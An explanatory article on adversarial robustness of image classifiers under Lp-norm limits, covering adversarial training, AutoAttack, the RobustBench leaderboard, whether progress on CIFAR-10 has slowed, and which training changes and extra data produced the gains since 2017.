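# Why progress on Lp-norm adversarial robustness slowed

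## What does it mean for an image classifier to be robust within an Lp norm?

An image classifier is a program, nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list such as cat, ship and truck. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that for every network they tested and every picture they tried, they could find a change too small for a person to notice that made the network give a wrong answer. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. To find them, they searched for the smallest change, measured by Euclidean length, that would push the network into a wrong class. After such changes AlexNet, then a well-known image network, labelled pictures of quite different things as ostriches. Random noise did far less harm, so the weakness lies in particular directions of change, which a search can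 find but random noise rarely matches.

An altered picture that fooled one network often fooled others too, even those with a different design or different training pictures. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) listed this among the main findings and added that simple linear classifiers have the same weakness. The 2013 group had already seen that a network could be trained on adversarial examples, but each example required a slow optimisation, which made this impractical at the time.

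These networks lacked adversarial robustness, the ability to keep the right label when someone deliberately makes a small change to the input. Much of the research since then has studied one version of the problem, in which the altered input must stay within a fixed distance of the original, and one small collection of pictures, CIFAR-10. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) call this problem simple, long-studied and still unsolved in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their best network labelled 74% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, while the best ordinary classifiers of the time got close to 100% of unaltered ones right.

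### Norms and radii

A CIFAR-10 picture is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. To a classifier it is therefore a list of 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually rescale from the range 0–255 to the range 0–1. The attacker's change is a second list of the same length, written δ, which the attacker adds to the first. An Lp norm is a rule for the size of δ, with one rule for each value of p. Two of them matter most here:

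- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.

The perturbation radius, epsilon (ε), is the largest Lp norm the attacker's perturbation may have. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced the public leaderboard that the field now uses to compare classifiers. For CIFAR-10, it kept the radii that earlier papers had settled on, 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2.

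An L-infinity radius of 8/255 lets the attacker change each of the 3,072 colour values by up to 0.031, about 3% of the range. Changing all of them by the full amount gives an L2 length of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74, which is roughly three and a half times the usual L2 radius of 0.5. That L2 radius is enough to change 254 of the values by 8/255, or all of them by a little over 2/255. It also lets the attacker change a single value by half its range, which the L-infinity limit forbids. Each limit therefore allows some changes that the other doesn't, and a score on one test does not convert into a score on the other.

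### The attacker and the two accuracies

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker knows and may do. On RobustBench, the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights (the "white-box" setting), and may add any perturbation δ within the radius. Assuming such a strong attacker prevents a defence from scoring well by relying on secrecy.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy, in its ideal form, is the share that it labels correctly under every allowed change. This is a worst-case measure, because an image counts as a failure if even one δ within the radius produces a wrong label. An early copy of the RobustBench table lists an undefended network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.00%, which means the attack succeeded on every image that the network had labelled correctly.

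Nobody can compute a classifier's exact robust accuracy by trying every allowed change to each image. Even if the attacker could only move each value up or down by exactly 8/255, an image with 3,072 values would have 2 to the power 3,072 combinations. Croce and colleagues point out that the exact calculation is NP-hard (no known method solves it efficiently in general) even for single-layer networks. So researchers run an attack and report the share of images the classifier still labels correctly.

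### Adversarial training

The defence behind most of the later results comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L is a number that is high when the network gives a wrong label or an unsure right one. Mądry and colleagues put the attacker inside that objective:

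$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its true label and S the set of allowed changes. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the allowed change that raises the loss most, and the defender solves the outer minimum by finding weights that keep this worst-case loss small. If the whole expression is close to zero, no allowed attack fools the network, including attacks not yet invented.

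For the inner problem they used projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random point within the radius and repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which a small change to each colour value raises the loss. PGD moves every value by a fixed step α in that direction. The projection Π then moves any value more than ε from its original back to that distance.

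One step of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 starts with a batch of training images. The computer changes each pixel value by a random amount of at most 8 units out of 255, then runs seven PGD updates of 2 units each with the network's weights frozen. Seven updates can move a value by 14 units, nearly the full 16 units from one edge of the allowed range to the other. The resulting images are the hardest versions PGD could find for the current network. The computer calculates the loss on them with their original labels and adjusts the weights to lower it, as in ordinary training. It then discards the altered images and attacks the originals afresh the next time they come up, because the weights have changed and the old attacks may no longer work. This takes several times as much computation as ordinary training.

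Treating the attacked images as fixed while updating the weights needs justification. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, provides it by showing that the gradient at the worst-case input also gives a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss. Strictly, the theorem does not apply, because neural networks have kinks where the derivative jumps and PGD finds only an approximate worst case. Mądry and colleagues admit this but report that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training anyway.

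Robustness depends heavily on the quality of the inner attack. Networks trained at large radii against the fast gradient sign method, which takes one large step along the sign of the gradient, learned to handle that attack but showed no robustness against PGD. The network trained against PGD did far better, correctly classifying 87.3% of clean CIFAR-10 test images, 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Current practice has changed little in outline. Bartoldson and colleagues use the same objective and update, with ten steps of 2/255 instead of seven.

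Mądry and colleagues also conjectured that no attacker who uses only gradients will find inputs with much higher loss than PGD does. They had restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. The conjecture has held up well for their own network but failed for many defences built by others, and those failures led to AutoAttack.

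### AutoAttack

By 2020, later attacks had broken many published defences, and readers could not tell good ideas from bad without testing each one independently. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced part of the problem to plain PGD. Its step size is fixed, and a poor choice can leave the attack stuck. A worse defect comes from its usual loss, cross-entropy. If a network is extremely confident in the right class, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has nothing to follow. A defender can cause this by accident, because multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant makes the gradient vanish without changing any decision. A 2019 defence by Atzmon and colleagues kept 79.67% accuracy against a cross-entropy attack but only 41.16% against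 an attack with a different loss.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order, with no settings for the user to choose:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss. This is PGD with an automatic step size. It begins with steps of twice the radius, checks its progress at set points, and halves the step if too few recent updates have raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving it restarts from the best point so far.
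2. Auto-PGD with the "difference of logits ratio" loss. This takes the gap between the score of the right class and the score of its best rival, and divides it by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Because of the division, multiplying all the scores by a constant has no effect. The attack aims in turn at each of nine wrong classes.
3. The targeted FAB attack. It looks for the smallest change that crosses into a chosen wrong class, where PGD looks for the most damaging change of a given size.
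4. Square Attack. This is a random search that uses only the network's output scores and no gradients at all, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

Each attack runs only on the images that survived the earlier ones, and robust accuracy is the share of images still correctly labelled at the end. The combination works because the attacks differ. On one defence by Pang and colleagues, the first attack left 89.48% of images correctly labelled and the second left none. On another, by Chan and colleagues, Square Attack left 71.43% and the second attack left 0.53%. Croce and Hein ran the four attacks on 49 published models that use no randomness, and for all but one, robust accuracy was lower than in the original paper. They did not claim to have built the ultimate attack, but recommended AutoAttack as the minimal test for any new defence. It is still the standard attack on RobustBench, according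 to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

An attack of this kind can only give an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Any image for which it finds a harmful change is certainly vulnerable, but it may miss harmful changes to other images. For example, Xiao and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 52.4% for their defence, and AutoAttack lowered the figure to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues then used Square Attack with thirty random restarts, a simple adaptive attack (one fitted to a particular defence), and lowered it to 7.40%.

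For adversarially trained networks, the bound seems to be fairly tight. The best two attacks on the network of Mądry and colleagues differed by 0.03 percentage points when the RobustBench paper appeared, and for the model that led the table in late 2020 a further attack lowered the score from 65.88% to 65.87%. But the attacks could agree because they all miss the same adversarial examples. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object in *Adversarial Frontiers* that AutoAttack offers no way to check how close it has come to the worst case, so a high score may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack. They compared other combinations of attacks with AutoAttack on 13 defences across a range of radii. Their combinations did at least as well on 10 of the 13 in L-infinity and on 12 in L2. The ranking also depends on the radius, and in L2 on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by five places or more when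 they varied it. These results don't show that the leading scores at 8/255 are far too high, but they are a good reason to distrust small differences in rank.

Certified robustness is a mathematical proof that no change within the radius alters the classifier's answer on a given image. The share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and that have such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy, often far below the true value. Occasionally this bound is close to the upper bound found by attacks. Croce and Hein cite a network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 93.32% certified accuracy and 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures.

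### What RobustBench leaves out

Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of classifier from their standard test because it can't evaluate them reliably. The first kind has gradients with respect to the input that are generally zero, for instance because the classifier first rounds the input to a few coarse levels. Gradient attacks get no useful information from such a model, and attacks without gradients are weaker. The second kind has random components, so its output on the same image may differ between runs, which changes the definition of robust accuracy. The third kind runs an optimisation loop each time it labels an image, and calculating a gradient through that loop takes a great deal of computation or is impossible.

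Croce and colleagues exclude all these kinds of defence because, in their experience, such defences mostly make attacks harder to run and do little to remove the adversarial examples. RobustBench's stated principles make an exception for defences with provable guarantees, some of which depend on randomness. Croce and colleagues concede that the rules may bias the leaderboard, and they promise to lift them once there is a reliable standard test for the excluded kinds. Until then, a good defence of an excluded kind can't appear in the ranking, which is a real drawback, though probably a smaller one than a table full of false scores.

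The leaderboard's organisers also guard against models that meet the rules but whose robustness AutoAttack still overestimates. Gradients should help an attacker, so AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. The organisers rerun AutoAttack on submitted models. The leaderboard also accepts results from outside adaptive attacks and shows the lowest robust accuracy found. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the L-infinity table and 20 on the L2 table.

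### Why researchers chose this problem

Before 2017, many defenders worked against particular known attacks, so it was unclear what a defence guaranteed against other attacks. The norm constraint solved this by fixing in advance the full set of changes a classifier must withstand. Mądry and colleagues gave this as a main benefit of their formulation, along with providing a number for how far a classifier is from the goal. Anyone with the weights can easily check that number by running AutoAttack, and groups with quite different methods can compare results on the same 10,000 test images.

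The other argument is that Lp robustness is a necessary part of a larger goal. People want classifiers that withstand any change a person would ignore, including rotations, odd lighting and stickers. Nobody knows how to specify all of these changes, but they surely include small changes to pixel values, so a classifier that fails on those is not robust in the wider sense either. Croce and colleagues call Lp robustness "a necessary but not sufficient notion" and warn that a good score does not show that a model is safe in real use. Critics have also asked whether real attackers would ever keep to an Lp limit.

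The argument that Lp robustness is necessary assumes that no change within the radius alters an image's correct label. If a change does alter it, a classifier that stops predicting the original label is not making a mistake. Croce and colleagues say that the usual radii are meant to keep the label correct, but Bartoldson and colleagues dispute that this always holds at 8/255 on 32×32-pixel images.

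## Has progress levelled off?

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rose quickly until October 2020 and more slowly afterwards. The apparent size of the slowdown depends on the measure used, and by one reasonable measure there was none.

### The record from 2017 to 2024

RobustBench tests old and new networks with AutoAttack, so their scores are comparable even where the original papers used weaker attacks. After Mądry and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues took the record in 2019 with TRADES, which penalises a network for changing its prediction under attack, and Carmon and colleagues took it later that year. Gowal and colleagues followed in October 2020, Rebuffi and colleagues in 2021, Wang and colleagues and then Peng and colleagues in 2023, and Bartoldson and colleagues in 2024. The dates below are when each paper first appeared online.

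| Date | Record holder | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | −0.24 |
| January 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | 84.92% | 53.08% | 0.12 |
| May 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | 89.69% | 59.53% | 0.39 |
| October 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | 91.10% | 65.87% | 0.66 |
| March 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | 92.23% | 66.56% | 0.69 |
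| February 2023 | Wang and colleagues | 93.25% | 70.69% | 0.88 |
| August 2023 | Peng and colleagues | 93.27% | 71.07% | 0.90 |
| April 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 1.03 |

The table omits a few smaller steps, such as 54.92% in 2019 and 60.04% in 2020. From June 2017 to October 2020 the record rose by 21.8 points, or about 6.6 points a year. From then to April 2024 it rose by 7.8 points, or about 2.2 a year. The record did not change for almost two years after March 2021, and then Wang and colleagues raised it by more than four points at once.

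Some slowing is to be expected on a scale that ends at 100%. Going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of the failures, while going from 90% to 95% removes half of them, which is presumably much harder. Log-odds allow for this. For a score p they equal

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and on this scale the step from 90% to 95% is as large as the step from 50% to 68%. The record's log-odds rose by about 0.27 a year up to October 2020 and by about 0.11 a year afterwards. The later rate is 40% of the earlier one, compared with 34% in plain percentage points, so nearness to 100% explains only a little of the slowdown.

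The true ceiling on robust accuracy may be lower than 100%, because an attack within the radius might change what a picture shows. If the ceiling were 90%, a figure used only for illustration, and log-odds were calculated against it, the later rate of progress would still be only 46% of the earlier one.

The same scores look better when expressed as failure rates. Under attack, the best network of 2017 failed on 55.96% of the test images and the best of 2024 failed on 26.29%, so the failure rate more than halved in seven years. About a quarter of the remaining failures (6.32 of the 26.29 points) are images that the 2024 network mislabels even without an attack. Progress still slowed by this measure, from removing about 14% of the remaining failures each year to about 7%.

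The slowdown disappears among networks trained without extra photographs. RobustBench marks networks that used real images from outside the CIFAR-10 training set, but it doesn't count synthetic images as extra data. Gowal and colleagues reached 65.87% with extra photographs and 57.14% without them. The record without extra photographs rose from 44.04% to 57.14% by October 2020, or 3.9 points a year, and then to 73.71% by April 2024, or 4.7 points a year. Progress also sped up when measured in log-odds.

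Some of that later speed was catching up, because synthetic images gave these networks the extra training data that Gowal and colleagues had got from real images. But the comparison shows that part of the overall record's early pace came from a gain that researchers could make only once. The slope of a trend line fitted to the years before 2020 includes this gain.

### The line that pointed to 90%

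In his 2024 talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher who has broken many published defences, showed an audience of AI alignment researchers a plot of the best CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack over time. The scores known in 2020 lay roughly on a straight line, and he said one could almost extend it to "something like 90% accuracy" by the time of the talk. He had tried to use a logit (log-odds) scale so that the line would not run past 100%. The scores from the next four years fell far below the line, and Carlini said, "We plateaued."

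The 90% figure is somewhat high. If the record in the table had kept rising after October 2020 at its earlier rate, it would have reached 89% by April 2024 with the rate measured in percentage points, but only 83% with it measured in log-odds. The actual score was 73.71%, more than nine points below even the lower projection, so Carlini is right that the trend broke. However, three years of data, beginning with the first defence that held up well, were not a strong basis for a forecast. "Plateaued" also fits 2021 and 2022 better than the period just before his talk, because three papers between February 2023 and April 2024 raised the record by more than seven points.

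Carlini suggested that the field may have made the problem too hard by giving the attacker so much freedom. The plot can't show whether this is the cause, because the line would also be flat if researchers had stopped trying.

### After April 2024

In the April 2026 copy of the RobustBench table, Bartoldson and colleagues' model still ranks first with 73.71% robust accuracy, two years after they published the result. No entry is dated 2025 or 2026. MeanSparse has a higher AutoAttack score, 75.28%, but it ranks lower because a stronger attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10%, and the table ranks it by that figure. *VanillaBench* (July 2026) names MeanSparse as the most robust model because it uses the AutoAttack score.

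At least one result that RobustBench doesn't list has a good claim to be the real record. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, AAAI 2025) reported 74.97% robust accuracy and 95.76% clean accuracy. Every record holder in the table above used a wide residual network, which passes small filters over the image. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches (here 256 patches of 2×2 pixels) and learns which patches to relate to each other. The best transformer on the RobustBench table for CIFAR-10 is a 2022 model with 57.58% robust accuracy.

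Transformers had done badly on small datasets because they overfit, so Wu and colleagues added 50 million synthetic images that Wang and colleagues had made with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. They trained with the TRADES loss and ten attack steps per batch. Their medium-sized transformer scored 56.85% against 40 steps of PGD when trained only on CIFAR-10's own images, and 73.77% when nine-tenths of its training images were synthetic. Its performance also depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. The transformer reached 94.35% clean accuracy with a newer optimiser called Lion, but only 75.06% with the one that wide residual networks normally use. To check whether Lion was simply better for every network, they also trained a wide residual network with it, and the robust accuracy changed only from 67.31% to 67.42%.

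The paper's abstract reports a gain of 3.9 points over the 71.07% of Peng and colleagues. Bartoldson and colleagues had already passed that score by the time the transformer experiments were mostly complete, and the gain over their result is 1.26 points, or 126 of the 10,000 test images. Longer training accounts for much of the result. After 2,000 passes through the data (epochs), the large transformer scored 72.17%, 1.1 points above the network of Peng and colleagues after equally long training on the same number of synthetic images. Continuing to 10,000 epochs added the other 2.8 points.

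Nobody outside the group seems to have confirmed the score. Wu and colleagues ran AutoAttack themselves, their paper doesn't link to the trained weights, and one of its tables lists 74.94% where the others list 74.97%. The score is still plausible, because no known attack has lowered the accuracy of the four best RobustBench networks that rely on adversarial training with no added component below their AutoAttack scores. The transformer is a network of this kind, so its true score is probably close to the reported one. If so, the record rose by a little over a point in the year after April 2024.

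Other claims missing from RobustBench are harder to judge. HyperAI's *Adversarial Defense On Cifar 10*, a page that collects published scores, lists 75.67% for a classifier built from a single diffusion model. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) includes AutoAttack scores of 71.18% and 73.05% for two other defences in a comparison. Defences built on image generators are often of the kinds that RobustBench excludes, so these scores are weaker evidence than the transformer's score. Still, the 75.67% score makes it unsafe to say that nothing has passed 73.71%.

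### Other datasets and norms

If the CIFAR-10 record slowed because of a limit on what classifiers can do, one might expect a similar slowdown on the other standard tests. Croce and colleagues publish tables for three of the standard tests. CIFAR-100 has pictures the same size as CIFAR-10's but 100 classes, and ImageNet has much larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Test | Record in 2020 | Record in February 2023 | Record in spring 2026 |
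|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 65.87% | 70.69% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 80.53% | 84.97% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 36.88% | 42.66% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 38.14% | 59.56% | 59.68% |

Between 2020 and February 2023, the ImageNet record rose by more than 21 points. It has risen by only 0.12 points since, which amounts to six of the 5,000 images RobustBench uses to test ImageNet models. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) notes that researchers had studied adversarial training closely on small images and older networks but had hardly explored it on ImageNet with modern designs, which probably explains why the jump came late. The paper's recipe was to start from a strong network already trained without attacks, augment the training images heavily and train for longer. The ImageNet scores of 2020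 were therefore low largely because few people had tried to raise them, and whether progress in those years looks stagnant or rapid depends on the dataset.

The records on CIFAR-100 and the L2 test have stood since Wang and colleagues set them in February 2023. Few groups seem to have made a large-scale attempt on either, so the lack of progress is weak evidence of a limit. Wu and colleagues point out that Bartoldson and colleagues ran their experiments only on CIFAR-10 in L-infinity. When Wu and colleagues trained their large transformer for the other two tests, they reported 44.07% on CIFAR-100 and 86.06% in L2, both more than a percentage point above the listed records. These scores lack outside confirmation too, but they suggest that the three-year standstill is partly due to a lack of serious attempts.

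### A hard limit, or fewer people trying?

The RobustBench table shows that fewer people were working on the problem. Its defended CIFAR-10 models for L-infinity include 25 published in 2020, 23 in 2021 and 17 in 2022, but only 4 in 2023, 10 in 2024 and none since. The number of entries fell before the record stopped improving. The top ten models are all among the 14 from 2023 and 2024, so the few people who continued did better than the many before them. If the field had reached a hard limit, one would expect many recent models to score just below the same value, but the table shows no such cluster.

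The lack of new results in the RobustBench table since 2024 may be partly due to how the table is updated. Researchers have to evaluate and submit their own models. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the RobustBench code had last changed on 31 March as of late August 2025. The transformer's absence shows that the table can miss a strong result.

Researchers have also continued to study questions about Lp attacks that don't require a record-breaking model. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) tries to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training by using a single attack step. Its method reaches 42.43% under AutoAttack at 8/255, slightly below what Mądry and colleagues achieved in 2017 with much more computation. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) examines attacks under another norm, which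 measures the total size of all the changes. Its CIFAR-10 model trained against L-infinity attacks is a small 2022 transformer that scores 56.14% on RobustBench, about 17 points below the leader.

This evidence fits a loss of interest better than a hard limit, but the two are difficult to separate because people also leave when the next point of accuracy takes too much computing power. Wu and colleagues, who trained on a large cluster of Google's AI chips, warn that the computing power their largest models need may put the work out of reach of groups with fewer resources.

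## Where did the gains since 2017 come from?

The CIFAR-10 record holders of 2017 and 2024 are almost 30 points apart in robust accuracy. They differ in their loss, training images, size and length of training, so comparing them can't show which change produced the gain. RobustBench lists each network's architecture and any additional training images, and some pairs of networks differ in only one of these. Nearly all the networks listed are wide residual networks, whose names give their depth and width, so a WideResNet-34-10 has 34 layers and a width multiplier of 10.

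*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) provides better-controlled evidence. The team trained more than 150 robust networks at DeepMind, mostly changing one factor at a time from a common baseline. When they trained the baseline ten times, its score varied by about a quarter of a point, so gains of half a point or less are hard to tell from chance.

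### Better training on the same images

Four RobustBench scores trace the progress of training methods on WideResNet-34-10 with only CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images. Mądry and colleagues have 44.04%, TRADES has 53.08%, TRADES with weight perturbation has 56.17%, and a 2022 method designed for larger radii has 58.04%. That is a gain of 14 points, nine of which arrived with TRADES. (The TRADES row uses a radius of about 7.9/255, a small advantage.)

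Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced TRADES. They start from the two ways in which a network can fail under attack. It may mislabel the image even without an attack, or it may label the image correctly but have a decision boundary, where its answer changes, within the attacker's radius. The robust error is exactly the sum of the two:

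$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The TRADES loss has a term for each:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(f(x),y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for the image x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two such lists differ. The first term improves accuracy on unaltered images. The second penalises any change in the probabilities within the radius, which pushes the decision boundary away from the images. The attack that finds the maximum starts from a slightly shifted image, because at the original image the two lists are identical and the gradient is zero.

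The weight β sets the balance between the terms. On ResNet-18, a smaller network, increasing β from 1 to 5 raised robust accuracy under PGD from 44.68% to 50.64% and lowered clean accuracy from 87.01% to 81.72%. The TRADES network on RobustBench uses β = 6.

A year later, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that a much simpler change, stopping training early, gives most of the same gain. When they repeated the training of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on the test images under ten steps of PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after epoch 100, when the learning rate (the size of each weight update) first drops. It fell to 48.6% by the end of training, although the network kept improving on the attacked training images. On ImageNet, robust accuracy fell much further, from 37.3% to 14.5%. Ordinary networks rarely suffer from this decline,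 called robust overfitting, and researchers usually train them for as long as possible.

The remedy is early stopping, which means testing the network under attack on held-out images during training and keeping the best-scoring copy. With early stopping, plain adversarial training reached 57.7% robust accuracy, compared with the 56.6% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES on the same architecture under the same 20-step attack. TRADES also depends on early stopping, since its robust accuracy fell to 49.4% when Rice and colleagues trained it to the end.

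AutoAttack scores show a similar pattern. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, trained a WideResNet-34-10 with plain adversarial training, kept the best checkpoint and measured 52.60% robust accuracy. That is 8.56 points above the network of Mądry and colleagues and 0.48 below TRADES. So most of the apparent gain from TRADES seems to come from choosing when to stop and from other training settings, such as ten attack steps instead of seven. Gowal and colleagues found a slightly larger gain from the TRADES loss, 1.1 points, when both methods used early stopping.

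Early stopping has a drawback of its own. In the ResNet-18 experiments of Wu, Xia and Wang, the network labelled only about 60% of attacked training images correctly when stopped near epoch 100, some 20 points fewer than at the end. They looked for a way to keep training without overfitting and proposed adversarial weight perturbation, which attacks the network's weights as well as its images:

$$\min_{w}\; \max_{\|v_l\| \le \gamma \|w_l\|} \rho(w+v)$$

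In this formula, w is the weights, ρ is the average loss on attacked images, and v is a change to the weights. The limit γ keeps the change in each layer l small, typically half a percent of the size of that layer's weights. In each training step, the computer attacks the images as usual, then shifts the weights in the direction that most raises the loss on them. It calculates the weight update at these shifted weights, applies it, and then undoes the shift. Training this way favours weights for which small changes do not raise the loss much, and it takes only about 8% longer.

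On ResNet-18, weight perturbation raised robust accuracy under PGD at the end of training from 44.44% to 54.73%. In a similar run, the best score at any point in training rose only from 52.79% to 55.39%. The method therefore mostly prevents robust accuracy from falling late in training. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) also attributes the gain mainly to suppressing robust overfitting, and finds that large changes to the weights lower the best robust accuracy.

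Weight averaging is simpler. It keeps a running average of the weights during training and uses that average for testing. Gowal and colleagues found that the averaged network stayed near its peak robust accuracy for about 25 epochs, which makes it easier to stop training at a good time. They also tried SiLU, a smoother version of the function that each unit applies to its input. The table gives the gain from each change with and without 500,000 extra photographs. The weight-perturbation figures come from Wu, Xia and Wang, who used a WideResNet-34-10 without the photographs and a WideResNet-28-10 with them. The other figures are for a WideResNet-28-10.

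| Change | Gain without extra photographs | Gain with extra photographs |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES loss | 1.11 | 1.04 |
| Weight averaging | 1.41 | 0.73 |
| SiLU | 0.80 | 1.13 |
| Weight perturbation | 3.09 | 0.52 |

Weight averaging helps about half as much when the network trains on extra images, and weight perturbation helps less than a fifth as much. Both work largely by limiting robust overfitting, which extra images also do. A method that gives a large gain on CIFAR-10's own images may therefore add little to a record attempt that uses many more.

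### More images

In 2019 Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images to the CIFAR-10 training set. They chose the images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier scored most highly for one of the ten classes, and used the classifier's predictions as labels. TRADES suits this data because the second term of its loss doesn't use the labels, so wrong labels do less damage.

Their robust accuracy of 59.53% is 6.45 points higher than that of TRADES, but this comparison understates the effect of extra data because their network was smaller. Gowal and colleagues kept the network and the loss fixed and found that extra data raised robust accuracy by 7.5 points, from 51.91% to 59.45%. Their best scores with and without extra photographs, 65.87% and 57.14%, both come from a WideResNet-70-16, although the two runs used different learning-rate schedules. According to Croce and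 colleagues, extra data also gives "a clear advantage" in clean accuracy.

The main reason seems to be that extra images delay robust overfitting. In 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 alone, a network sees each image 200 times and can learn the attacked versions of that particular image. In the 400-epoch baseline that Gowal and colleagues ran with extra photographs, it saw each added photograph only about 20 times. They also varied the length of training. Without extra photographs, going from 200 to 400 epochs lowered robust accuracy from 50.80% to 50.16%. With them it rose from 57.37% to 58.41%, and it fell only after another doubling. Rice and colleagues likewise saw no severe robust overfitting with extra photographs. They had tried penalties on large weights and two ways of altering training images, and none clearly beat early stopping. Only extra photographs did so, raising the best robust accuracy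 of a ResNet-18 from 53.3% to 59.8%. (A theorem on how many examples robust learning needs gives another reason to expect a benefit from more data.)

The extra images have to resemble the originals. When Gowal and colleagues selected a new set of photographs with their own classifier, 200,000 of them gave 57.29% robust accuracy, 500,000 gave 59.12% and a million gave 58.89%. The last difference is within the noise, but doubling the number brought no benefit. They took the best matches first, so each enlargement added pictures less likely to belong to any CIFAR-10 class.

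Synthetic data avoids this shortage. In 2021, DeepMind researchers trained an image generator on only CIFAR-10's training images and used its output as extra data. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi et al., 2021) reached 64.20% robust accuracy on WideResNet-70-16 with a million synthetic images. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal et al., 2021) reached 66.10% with 100 million, slightly above the 65.87% from half a million real photographs.

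Generated images help partly because a classifier otherwise trains on the same few images too often, and a generator can supply new ones without limit. They help even though the generator was trained only on images that the classifier could have used directly. Gowal and colleagues (2021) found that even images drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution, which look nothing like photographs, improved robustness.

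Rebuffi and colleagues explain this with three conditions that together are sufficient for generated data to help. The ordinary classifier that labels the images must be accurate enough. The generator must rarely produce adversarial examples for that classifier, since their labels would be wrong, and it must produce realistic images often enough. A robust network trained on this data learns to match the ordinary classifier's predictions over a much wider range of inputs, while the adversarial loss trains it to predict the same label throughout the neighbourhood of each input.

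The third condition also explains why the quality of the generator matters. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the 2021 generator with a newer diffusion model that had a lower FID, meaning that the statistics of its images were closer to those of real ones. With 50 million synthetic images and no photographs from outside CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-70-16 reached 70.69%. A WideResNet-28-10 reached 67.31% with 20 million images, 3.9 points more than with 100 million from the older generator. The number of images can't explain that gain, though other changes to the training recipe may account for some of it.

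The scores for the two sizes of network are:

| Images beyond CIFAR-10's own | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|
| None (2020) | – | 57.14% |
| 500,000 photographs (2020) | 62.76% | 65.87% |
| 1 million synthetic (2021) | 60.73% | 64.20% |
| 100 million synthetic (2021) | 63.38% | 66.10% |
| 20 million synthetic, better generator (2023) | 67.31% | – |
| 50 million synthetic, better generator (2023) | – | 70.69% |

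The columns are less clean than the rows, because the groups also changed their training recipes between 2020 and 2023.

### Larger networks and better designs

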